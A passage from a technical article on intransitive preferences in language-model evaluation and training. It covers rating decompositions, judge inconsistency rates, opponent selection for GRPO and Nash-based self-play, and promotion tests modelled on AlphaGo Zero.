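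Judges' errors also produce cycles. A judge who tosses a coin for each pair will put three outputs in a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Such errors average out over many comparisons, but a small sample may contain a cycle by chance. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked eight language models by their results in Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full data contained none.

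Some inconsistency is systematic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how its developers cleaned preference data, finds that cycles tend to come from conflicting groups of annotators, subjective tasks, and answers that differ in style but little in substance. In the last case, a judge may decide one comparison on tone and the next on layout. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether language models' own choices, including choices in moral dilemmas, could come from a single ranking plus independent noise. If they did, then whenever A beats B and B beats C more often than not, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Every model violated this rule on every dataset, by more than noise could explain. The models were choosing between options rather than judging writing, but the results make it harder to attribute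 a model judge's cycles to chance.

### Splitting results into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact way to separate what ratings can represent from what they cannot. For versions i and j, let a(i, j) be the Elo gap implied by their direct comparisons alone. Then

a(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

Here r(i) is the average of version i's gaps with every version in the pool, counting the gap with itself as zero. These averages are the transitive part. The remainder c(i, j) is the cyclic part. With three versions it has the same size for every pair, one third of the triangle sum

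a(v1, v0) + a(v2, v1) + a(v0, v2)

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce all the win rates exactly only if this sum is zero for every triangle. In the 70% cycle, the sum is 442 points, so the cyclic part is 147 points per pair and the averages are all zero. In the earlier example with win rates of 65%, 60% and 68%, the sum is only 47 points, so the cyclic part is 16 points per pair. The average for v1 is then 92 points above that for v0, and the average for v2 is 147 points above it, almost the same as in the maximum-likelihood fit.

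That example also shows that results can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. The cyclic part takes 16 points off v2's 147-point lead over v0, which leaves v2 comfortably ahead. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a statistical test that rejects the ratings shows that the cyclic part is not zero, but the results become intransitive only when that part dominates.

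As the pool of versions grows, ratings can leave more of the results unexplained. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), describing the cyclic part of the results for m versions takes (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent numbers. For ten versions, that is 36 numbers, compared with nine for the ratings.

Several methods describe the cyclic part with a few extra numbers per version. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, mElo, gives each version a score s and, in its simplest form, two further numbers x and y:

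log-odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j) + x(i) × y(j) − y(i) × x(j)

This can represent the 70% cycle exactly. The three versions get equal scores, and their points (x, y) are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.99.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried mElo on eight Go programs. A variant of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network variant beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network variant 60% of the time. mElo predicted the winner in all three of these pairs, while Elo got two wrong. mElo used 24 numbers to describe 28 pairs, so its closer fit is unsurprising.

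Bertrand and colleagues use two numbers per player, a strength u and a consistency v:

log-odds that i beats j = v(i) × v(j) × (u(i) − u(j))

A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. The method can describe the version that beat both rivals only 55% of the time by giving it the highest strength and a very low consistency. It can also describe a cycle if some consistencies are negative, but "strength" then loses its usual meaning. The researchers hid 20% of the pairs in each of many games and predicted their results from the rest, a fairer test than fit alone. On average their method predicted better than Elo, with the largest gains in strongly cyclic games. On randomly generated results, the extra numbers fitted noise and made predictions worse. A laboratory with only three versions cannot run this test, because two numbers per version can reproduce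 any three win rates.

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, finds a mixture of versions that no version beats on average, rather than ranking the versions from weakest to strongest. In the 70% cycle, each version makes up a third of the mixture. Adding two exact copies of v1 would split v1's third among the three and leave the other versions' shares unchanged, so the method isn't sensitive to how often the laboratory saves a version.

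### How often judgements of text form cycles

Most measurements concern language models as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge pairs of answers that other models gave to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's preferences. In four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which these preferences were non-transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) made a similar measurement for three judges of long answers to questions.

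| Judge | Source | Non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate of cycles was not far from the 25% that coin tosses would give. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences flipped when the answers swapped places, so averaging the two orders often left no real preference. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models were similar in quality. It also produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias was not the only cause.

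The two studies' rates are not directly comparable. *LFQA-HP-1M* excludes triples in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, because these can't form a cycle, so its rates are probably higher than they would be if it counted all triples. Ties affect the rates even more. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Most people would find such a judgment reasonable when two small differences add up to a noticeable one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties cause 85% to 90% of transitivity violations, so a high published rate may include few cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

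It is also unclear whether better judges solve the problem. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that weaker judges are more intransitive, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' results. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites evidence that inconsistency does not fall steadily as judges become more capable, and Gemini-2.5's rate is consistent with that.

There seems to be no comparable published rate for human judges of text. The Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the Arena votes well, but that does not show that versions form cycles. *TASTE* (2026), a study in which designers ranked AI-generated graphics, uses a method that would also work for text. Five people rank four outputs to the same prompt, and the researchers check whether the majority's preferences contain a cycle. Cycles are less common than random rankings would produce when all the raters share a weak preference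 order, and more common when the raters split into factions with opposing tastes.

### Whether cycles are too weak to matter

There is good evidence that a few percent of contradictory judgements will disappear in the average. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another, which makes 1,140 sets of three, and found no cycle between whole models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. A few cycles appeared when it judged each pair only once, in a randomly assigned order. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a correction for relatedness roughly halved the error in the odds between related models but barely changed the leaderboard.

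Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, in games people enjoy, cycles are most common among players of middling skill, who can have many styles that counter one another. Cycles become rarer towards the top, because the best players have few weaknesses left to exploit. They found this pattern in nine games. They also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the proof relies on players signalling to each other through their moves, and the strategies involved are weak. The proof does not apply to comparisons between two model outputs, because the outputs do not respond to each other. It is also unclear whether the spinning-top pattern applies, because judges' tastes do not necessarily converge as the writing improves. Someone who prefers brevity may go on preferring it however good the longer answer becomes.

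The reply is weakest where the gaps are small. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. The triangle sum is 33 Elo points, which might be chance with roughly 800 instructions, but a real effect of that size would be easy to overlook.

Suppose each of two successive versions is truly 10 points better than the last, a typical step for Meta's character models, and a cyclic effect adds 11 points to each comparison between neighbours and subtracts 11 from the direct comparison of v2 with v0. The comparisons between neighbours would show gains of 21 points each, or 42 in total, while the direct comparison would show a lead of only 9. The versions still don't form a cycle, but the chain makes progress look more than twice as large as the true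 20 points. The same distortion would hardly matter with a true lead of 300 points, so cyclic effects are mainly a concern when a laboratory compares last week's version with this week's, rather than when it checks whether months of training have helped.

Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by win rate against a fixed baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all the rankings. Sampling error alone would cause some of these changes. Fitting ratings to a full round robin instead of using a single baseline slightly raised the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking, from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for answer length.

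### A procedure for finding cycles

*The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that Arena can score models without comparing every pair, because transitivity lets it infer the missing results. A laboratory that wants to test transitivity has to judge some of those missing pairs. A reasonable schedule compares each new version with the previous two versions and with v0. For v0 to v10, this takes 27 of the 55 possible pairs and includes 25 triangles, or sets of three versions that have all been compared with one another. Comparing only neighbouring versions produces no triangles. Checking triangles is also enough to detect a longer cycle if the laboratory has judged every pair of versions in it. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

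The three pairwise comparisons used to check for a cycle among three versions should use the same judges, prompts and sampling settings in the same period. If a laboratory compared v1 with v0 in January and v2 with both in June, a change in the judges could look like a cycle. Judging the January pair again in June rules out this explanation.

The chi-squared test from the three-version example extends to the whole schedule. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of judged pairs minus the number of versions plus one, which is 17 here, and a total above 27.6 would occur by chance 5% of the time. If the total is higher than that, the triangle sums help locate the problem. With 400 comparisons per pair and win rates near 50%, a triangle sum has a standard error of about 30 points, so only sums beyond about 59 points are significant at the 5% level, and about one of the 25 triangles would exceed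 that by chance. Detecting a sum of 33 points with 80% probability would take about 2,600 comparisons per pair, while the 70% cycle would be obvious after a few dozen. These figures assume independent comparisons.

To claim a cycle, the laboratory needs each of the three versions to clearly beat the next, with a win rate of at least 55% over 400 comparisons per pair. It should confirm the result on fresh comparisons, because it selected the triangle for looking unusual. It can then fit separate ratings for different groups of judges and kinds of prompt. If differing tastes caused the cycle, the triangle sums should shrink within each group. If they don't, or if the three win rates add up to well over 200%, the laboratory should have the same people judge some pairs again with the outputs in the opposite order, to see how often they contradict themselves.

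When the test finds no misfit, a rating is a fair summary, provided that the laboratory also publishes the schedule and the size of misfit it could have detected. When the test does find a misfit, the laboratory should replace the single rating with a table of pairwise win rates and the number of comparisons behind each, and add ratings for each group of judges if the groups disagree. It should also say whether any version beats all the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a version must exist if there is no cycle, and one may exist even if there is a cycle. For example, if v0, v1 and v2 form a cycle but v3 beats all three, the order of those three is meaningless, but v3 is still the best version.

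## Choosing the opponent as the policy improves

A lab that is measuring progress can choose which finished versions to compare after training. If it uses wins as the reward, it needs an opponent for every output during training, and an improving policy will eventually beat any fixed opponent nearly every time.

In the simplest reward of this kind, the policy writes eight outputs to a prompt and a judge compares each one with the opponent's output. A win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and GRPO then normalises the rewards within the group. Researchers have tried or proposed four kinds of opponent:

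| Opponent | Win rate as the policy improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed early version | Rises towards 100% | The signal fades once the policy nearly always wins |
| Previous version | Climbs from 50% in each round, then drops back | Hides total progress and can follow a cycle |
| Current policy | Stays at 50% | Shows no progress and can go round a cycle |
| Rated pool | Depends on which opponents the ratings select | Needs accurate ratings and a supply of strong opponents |

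### When a fixed opponent loses too often

GRPO gets no signal from a group with equal rewards, which here means eight wins or eight losses. If each output wins independently with probability p, the share of groups with no signal is p^8 + (1 − p)^8.

| Win rate | Elo lead over the opponent | Groups of eight without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 70 | 1.7% |
| 75% | 191 | 10% |
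| 90% | 382 | 43% |
| 95% | 512 | 66% |
| 99% | 798 | 92% |

When the policy wins 95% of the time, the laboratory has to generate and judge about three groups to get one the policy can learn from. An opponent that is far too strong is just as bad, since a policy that wins 5% of the time loses all eight comparisons in 66% of groups.

The true share of groups with no signal is probably higher, because some prompts are easier to win than others. If the policy always wins on 90% of the prompts and wins half the time on the rest, its average win rate is still 95%, but 90% of the groups have no signal.

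Most of the remaining groups contain a single loss. Normalisation gives the losing output an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven winners 0.38, so the update mainly makes the losing output less likely. If the judge picks the wrong output in a few percent of comparisons, many of these losses are the judge's mistakes. Using the judge's estimated probability of a win as the reward would avoid exact ties, but outputs with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98 are hardly easier to learn from than tied ones.

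### The previous version as opponent

The laboratory can keep the contest close by making each saved version the next opponent. At the start of a round, the policy is identical to its opponent and wins half the time. Suppose the laboratory saves the policy and starts a new round whenever the win rate reaches 60%. The win rate then falls back to 50%, and at every point fewer than 2% of groups lack a signal.

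After ten such rounds, the newest version is 704 Elo points above v0 and beats it 98% of the time, if the gains add up. The training log shows only ten identical climbs from 50% to 60%, and a chart of each version's win rate against its predecessor is flat.

A policy that makes no progress could produce the same kind of log. In the 70% cycle, a policy that learns to beat its latest version would return to v0's behaviour after three rounds, even though each round ended with a 70% win rate. Comparing the newest version with an old one, as an anchor panel does, distinguishes progress from cycling.

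### The current policy as opponent

The opponent can also change at every training step. *Pref-GRPO* did this by comparing the outputs in a group with one another. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to whether this approach is sound.

*RRC* (ranking-based reward construction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is by a different team from *Pref-GRPO*. Its judge model writes out its reasoning before choosing, and the method turns its choices into rewards in two ways. One reward counts an output's wins within its group, as in *Pref-GRPO*. The other counts how many of eight stored outputs, called anchors, the output beats. A frozen reference policy writes the anchors before training.

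They argue for frozen anchors by looking at what happens if the current policy writes the anchors itself. The expected reward J then depends on the policy's parameters in two ways, and its gradient has two terms:

∇J = average of r(y) × ∇ ln π(y) + average of ∇r(y)

The first term improves the policy. Wang and colleagues call the second term baseline drift. It arises because the anchors improve along with the policy, so an output of unchanged quality scores lower than before. They conclude that the objective changes with every update, which makes the gradients noisier and training less stable. The second term is zero when the anchors are frozen.

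The formula is correct, but the training code follows only its first term and treats the rewards as fixed numbers. Without ties, a policy's win rate against itself is always one half, so J is constant and its gradient is zero. The two terms therefore cancel exactly, and an algorithm that followed both would learn nothing.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a draft on learning from comparisons alone, derives the update that the first term produces. Suppose the policy samples K outputs independently and the judge compares every pair. An output's average result against the other K − 1, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, is an unbiased estimate of its expected result against the policy. The expected update is therefore the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. This is in effect the previous-version method with a new version at every step.

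Each step thus has a clear objective, but the policy must also improve over the whole sequence of steps. Yu proves that it does if every output has a fixed quality. The expected update is then zero only when all the outputs the policy still produces are equally good. If a better output exists, this resting point is unstable, because training increases any small probability of producing it. If the policy produces only the best outputs, training reduces any small probability of worse ones.

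The probability of the best outputs can fall along the way. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of rewards and policies, it was falling in 3.2% of cases. In one of these, the policy wrote the two best outputs 5.6% of the time and a second-best output 68% of the time. The second-best output gained probability faster because it beat the poor outputs and the policy wrote it so often.

The moving target in *RRC* does little harm when outputs have a consistent order. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger opponent lowers every output's chance of winning but doesn't change their order. Changing the opponent can reverse the order of two rewards only if preferences don't follow a single order, as in a cycle. Yu's stability proof doesn't cover that case because it assumes outputs have fixed quality, which rules out cycles.

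Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with both rewards and with an older one, the judge's stated probability that an output beats the policy's most likely output. With their larger judge, and with a policy that reasons before answering, the results were as follows:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
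| Judge's probability of a win | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins among current outputs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against frozen anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |

Frozen anchors did slightly better on all five tests, but with the smaller judge they did worse on AlpacaEval 2, at 35.8 against 36.4. That test has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.7 points, more than the 0.6-point difference. The claim about stability remains untested because no run isolated the effect of freezing the anchors by drawing them from the current policy instead.

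Fewer comparisons cannot explain the shorter training time either, because comparing eight outputs with eight anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing all pairs among eight outputs takes 28. By the paper's formula, anchors save comparisons for a group of eight outputs only if there are at most three anchors.

Using several anchors slows saturation. At a 95% win rate, if the results are independent, every output beats all eight anchors in about 4% of groups, compared with 66% for a single opponent. At a 99% win rate, the figure for eight anchors rises to 53%, so a frozen set only delays saturation.

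Comparing the policy with itself creates a different problem, because many of the comparisons are close and judges are least reliable on close comparisons. Yu tested this by training policies to land a simulated spacecraft on the left half of a pad, with a language model ranking written descriptions of the attempts. Before training, the judge preferred left landings to right ones in 98% of pairs. But in the first trial, every attempt in all five training runs crashed. Early in training, nearly all comparisons were between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speed and leg contact needed to tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

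With fuller descriptions, 99% of the attempts that did not crash ended on the left. But only 27% landed, compared with 92% with error-free comparisons at the same intervals. The judge's choices were still close to chance when two crashes were nearly equal.

Such errors do less harm than errors on clear cases. In another of Yu's tests, reversing 25% of results at random cut the average landing score from 262 to 70, while a similar number of errors concentrated near ties lowered it only to 258. The policies were small networks on control tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to text.

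A policy can also win more often but be worse on average, whichever opponent it faces. In Yu's example, one option is always worth 0 and another is worth 1 90% of the time and −20 otherwise. The second option wins 90% of comparisons, so training favours it, although its average value is −1.1. For a language model, the second option might be a style of advice that is usually a little more helpful but occasionally dangerous.

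Using the true values as rewards did not solve this under GRPO. The policy chose the option with the lower average in all 20 runs, because dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the rare large loss. With an update that omits this division, the policy chose the better option.

### What training can guarantee when preferences form a cycle

When preferences form a cycle, no output is best, and all three opponents described so far can give the policy a misleading training signal. If v0, v1 and v2 stand for the three writing styles in the 70% cycle, a policy trained against a fixed v0 learns v1's style, which loses to v2's. Training against the latest version moves the policy around the cycle in large steps, and comparing the policy with itself can also move it around the cycle, but in small steps.

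A Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, can replace the best output as the goal of training. Here it means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, this policy uses each style for a third of its outputs, like the mixture that Nash averaging finds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this goal in preference-based training to a 2023 paper by Wang, Liu and Jin. An equilibrium always exists, and if some reward does explain the preferences, the equilibrium is the best policy for that reward.

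*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the difference with three groups of people whose preferences over three outputs form a cycle. When the first group makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each, a policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores always writes the first output. If the first group grows to 36.3% and the others shrink to 31.8% each, that policy always writes the second. The equilibrium policy hardly changes, writing each output between 30% and 37% of the time in both cases.

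*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single policy can approach an equilibrium by competing with itself. Each output's reward is the share of the policy's other outputs that it beats. The proof requires a "no-regret" learning algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Gradient descent on the policy's probabilities is an example.

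The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from every training step, but the final policy may still be circling the equilibrium. To use the average, a laboratory would have to keep many versions and pick one at random for each prompt, or train a new policy to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' parameters generally does not average their output probabilities.

Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks. When they combined different groups' preferences into a cycle, the method consistently found the equilibrium, while training with a reward model always settled on one behaviour.

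*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives a guarantee for the last policy. In its method, Nash-MD, the opponent m is a mixture of the current policy π and the starting version π0:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × π0(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η × probability that y beats m)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", η is the step size and τ is the strength of a KL penalty. Mixing in the starting version pulls the policy slightly back toward it at each step, which damps the circling. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). Bringing this bound below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps with τ = 0.1 and about 800,000 with τ = 0.01.

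The equilibrium in this theorem is for a game that includes the KL penalty, so a rival that moves further from the starting version can still beat the equilibrium policy. With τ = 0.01, a rival with a KL divergence from the starting version 10 higher than the equilibrium policy's could win up to 60% of comparisons. The proof also assumes that the probability of every possible output can be adjusted separately and that win rates are known exactly, and neither is true for a language model.

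The paper also tested several opponents in practice, by training a model to summarise texts. Google's PaLM 2 judged the results:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting version | Against the policy trained on a fixed opponent | Against the policy trained on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version, fixed | 94.3% | – | 21.1% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 78.9% | – |
| Mixture, weight 1/8 on the starting version | 98.2% | 83.7% | 59.2% |
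| Mixture, weight 3/4 on the starting version | 96.5% | 65.8% | 31.0% |
| Running average of past parameters | 97.0% | 74.3% | 44.5% |

The policy in the first row trained specifically to beat the starting version, yet it beat that version less often than the other policies did. Saturation is a plausible cause. Without normalisation within groups, the differences in reward are small compared with the KL penalty once nearly every output has a high chance of winning.

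The win rates in this experiment show no sign of cycles. They imply Elo gaps of 487 points between the starting version and the first policy, 229 between the first policy and the second, and 705 between the starting version and the second. The first two gaps sum to 716, within 11 points of the third. The mixture with weight 1/8 beat every other model in the study, including an ordinary RLHF model, against which its win rate was 59.8%. However, the paper cautions that this last comparison is unfair because the two models' reward signals differ. The experiment is good evidence for changing the opponent as the policy improves, but it doesn't show that the theory's protection against cycles matters for text.

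Later work has tried to extend the guarantee to more realistic policies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a method for multi-turn conversations that also makes the last policy converge. The speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability that the starting version gives to any output, which is close to zero for a language model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies that share parameters across outputs, as neural networks do. It proves that the last policy converges with high probability even under plain self-play, but it also finds a possible limit on stability. To address this, it proposes Nash Prox, which embeds the self-play updates in a proximal-point scheme, a general technique that discourages large moves away from a recent policy. The paper also reports a trial on language models.

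*RRC* treats cycles as mistakes by the judge. Wang and colleagues discard the least supported preferences until a consistent ranking remains, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger. Discarding them makes sense if the contradictions are noise, but if they come from groups of people with different tastes, it removes the information that an equilibrium method would use.

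### A pool of opponents chosen by rating

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, let Elo ratings choose the opponent. Their team, at the Chinese education company Zuoyebang, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B against three other models from the same family. For each prompt, the probability of choosing opponent k is proportional to

exp(−|R(policy) − R(k)| / T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the rule favours opponents with ratings close to the policy's. Wins and losses serve as the reward, again with GRPO. An output more than 300 words longer than the opponent's automatically earns 0. Another model, Qwen3-14B, judges every comparison.

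Zhao and colleagues set the starting ratings by hand, according to model size and their estimate of ability. They gave the policy 1350, Qwen2.5-14B 1400, Qwen2.5-32B 1700 and Qwen3-8B 2000. Their sampling rule then gives these shares:

| Temperature | Shares of the 14B, 32B and Qwen3-8B opponents at the start | Shares once the policy is above 2000 | Policy's reported final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
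| 20 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2400 |
| 200 | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% | 3.9%, 17.5%, 78.6% | 2300 |
| 2000 | 38.4%, 33.1%, 28.5% | 28.5%, 33.1%, 38.4% | 2000 |

At T = 20, training switched abruptly from one opponent to the next between steps 500 and 600, and the policy's AlpacaEval win rate later fell from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. At T = 200, training changed opponents gradually and results stayed strong. At T = 2000, the policy met all three opponents about equally often throughout and did consistently worse. The researchers recommend T = 200.

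These final ratings are hard to interpret because the opponents' ratings never change. The hand-set values imply that Qwen3-8B would beat Qwen2.5-14B 97% of the time, but the paper reports no comparison between them. If the values are wrong, the policy's rating depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose the policy wins 85% of its comparisons with each of the three opponents. Its rating would settle at about 2300 if it met only Qwen3-8B, but at about 2110 if it met all three equally often. Two temperatures could therefore give ratings 190 points apart without any difference in strength.

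A more basic problem is that the printed update rule makes the rating noisy. It adds up the ordinary Elo updates for all the comparisons in a batch, with K = 32 and a batch size of 128. If the policy and its opponent are evenly matched, chance alone gives the summed update a standard deviation of 32 × √(128 × 0.25), or about 181 points per step.

Even without randomness in the game results, the rating could not settle under this rule. If the rating is 50 points too low, the predicted win rate is 42.9% when the true rate is 50%. The sum then adds about 293 points, which leaves the rating 243 points too high. The next step subtracts more than 1,200. Within a few steps, the rating swings between roughly 1,000 points too low and 1,000 too high.

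Ratings like these could not produce the gradual transitions that Zhao and colleagues describe at T = 200. Averaging over the batch instead of summing could produce them, because the random movement per step would fall to about 1.4 points and errors would shrink steadily. The experiments probably used an average or something equivalent. If so, the published formula is wrong, and anyone who implements it as printed will get a useless rating.

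The main results compare the pool with each opponent used alone, and with two other methods. "Scores" uses a conventional reward model with GRPO. DNO, or direct Nash optimisation, learns from winning and losing outputs, in this case against a fixed Qwen2.5-14B. Each cell gives the results after 100, 300 and 500 training steps:

| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | MT-Bench |
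|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Scores | 41.3, 47.8, 49.0 | 35.0, 33.2, 37.4 | 7.81, 7.91, 7.79 |
| DNO | 32.6, 33.2, 32.5 | 31.7, 33.2, 32.2 | 7.95, 7.92, 7.97 |
| Fixed Qwen2.5-14B | 46.4, 45.8, 48.2 | 35.1, 35.0, 35.8 | 7.98, 7.99, 7.99 |
| Fixed Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9, 47.2, 51.2 | 36.2, 34.5, 35.6 | 7.79, 7.96, 7.89 |
| Fixed Qwen3-8B | 44.0, 44.2, 46.5 | 35.9, 32.6, 34.3 | 7.81, 8.15, 7.86 |
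| Rated pool | 46.2, 48.1, 51.2 | 36.1, 35.0, 38.0 | 8.03, 8.04, 7.82 |

Zhao and colleagues see a clear order, with training on scores worst, training against fixed opponents better and training against the rated pool best. The table only partly supports this. At step 500, the model trained against the pool has the same win rate, 51.18%, as the model trained against the fixed 32B opponent. The model trained on scores has a higher win rate than two of the three models trained against fixed opponents, and a higher one than all three after the correction for length.

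The pool's best result is its length-corrected 38.0%, only 0.6 points above training on scores. A difference that small on 805 prompts is well within sampling error, and the table includes no measure of variation between training runs.

The paper claims that the opponent pool leads on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, at steps 100 and 300. At step 300, however, the fixed Qwen3-8B opponent produced a higher score, 8.15 against the pool's 8.04. At step 500, the pool's score was 7.82, slightly below the original model's 7.84.

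In a separate experiment, the policy trained against a frozen copy of its own starting model, the opponent most relevant to training against earlier versions. Its AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 44.5% to 49.2%, and its MT-Bench scores were 8.09 at step 300 and 8.05 at step 500, both higher than with the pool. When the policy trained against a much weaker opponent, with 1.5 billion parameters, its AlpacaEval win rate reached only 39.8% at step 300 and fell to 37.6% by step 500. This is consistent with saturation, although the paper doesn't report how often the policy beat that opponent during training.

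Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the pool's late decline on MT-Bench cannot be right. They write that Qwen3-8B, by then the main opponent, "degraded significantly" from 8.15 to 7.86, but those are the scores of the policy trained against it. Qwen3-8B was frozen, and the researchers had generated and stored all of its answers before training, so it could not get worse. They make the same mistake in explaining the drop at T = 20.

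Saturation may have contributed to both declines. If the final ratings are roughly right, the policy at T = 20 was beating Qwen3-8B about 91% of the time, and 47% of its groups would have had no signal. Once the policy surpasses the strongest member of a pool, the pool works much like a fixed opponent. The policy may also have over-optimised for the judge's preferences, and the published results are not enough to separate the two causes.

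The judge was weak, at least on creative writing. The researchers tested it on pairs of texts that experts had graded from 1 to 5. It chose the better text in 55.1% of comparisons when the grades differed by one, 63.5% when they differed by two, 64.4% by three, and only 56.2% by four. Its scores for single texts were even worse, with almost no relation to the experts' grades. The researchers calculate from these results that direct comparison is 4.5 times less noisy than scoring, but that figure uses only the pairs one grade apart. For pairs four grades apart, the ratio is 1.4. People judged none of the comparisons used in training.

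*Elo-Evolve* therefore does not show that a rated pool works better than a well-chosen fixed opponent. It also did not test a pool of the policy's own earlier versions, but the sampling rule would work for one. Suppose that successive versions are 70 points apart and the policy is now 70 points above the latest saved version. With T = 200, it would meet that version in about 30% of comparisons, the one before in about 21%, and earlier versions progressively less often. With T = 20, it would meet the latest saved version 97% of the time, which is nearly the same as training against that version alone.

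Such a pool would not run out of strong opponents, because every saved version joins it. It would also handle cycles better than a single opponent would, because versions in a balanced cycle have equal ratings and the rule would choose them equally often. This resembles fictitious play, a method in which each new strategy is the best reply to the mixture of all earlier ones. In fictitious play, that mixture converges to an equilibrium.

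The ratings would have to come from recorded comparisons between the versions. At T = 200, a rating error of 100 points can change how often the policy meets a version, relative to the others, by a factor of 1.6. At T = 20, the factor is 148, and the policy might never meet the opponent that suits it best.

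## Deciding by rating which version to keep

A laboratory has to choose which version to release and, in some training methods, which one to start the next stage of training from. A version's rating is the same for every output, which makes it useless as a reward but is no drawback when comparing whole versions.

### The promotion test

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind that learned entirely from games against itself, automatically chose which version to keep. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the rule. Training saved a new version every 1,000 steps, and each one played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new best version, generated the next batch of self-play games and served as the opponent for later candidates. The researchers required this margin "to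 avoid selecting on noise alone".

A candidate that is exactly as good as the current best will win 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. It needs 221 wins to pass, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. If ten such candidates take the test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The same calculation gives the chance of passing for better and worse candidates:

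| True win rate against the current best | Elo lead | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | −17 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 52.5% | 17 | 15% |
| 55% | 35 | 48% |
| 57.5% | 53 | 83% |
| 60% | 70 | 98% |

The test is good at keeping out worse versions but rejects most small improvements. The largest single improvement among Meta's character models, a win rate of 52.5%, would have passed about one time in seven.

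For AlphaGo Zero, a rejection did little harm because training continued from the latest parameters whether or not they had passed. The test only decided which version generated the data and which version later candidates had to beat. Five successive gains of 10 Elo points would each be too small to pass alone, but together they make a candidate that wins 57% of its games and passes about 79% of the time. A laboratory that discards every rejected version and restarts from the old one would lose these gains.

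Candidates that passed by luck did little direct harm, since they were about as good as the versions they replaced. Such passes are still common in a long run. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 700,000 steps, enough for 700 candidates. If the program had stopped improving, about 14 of them would have passed by luck. Adding up their winning margins would inflate the ratings, as may have happened with Leela Zero.

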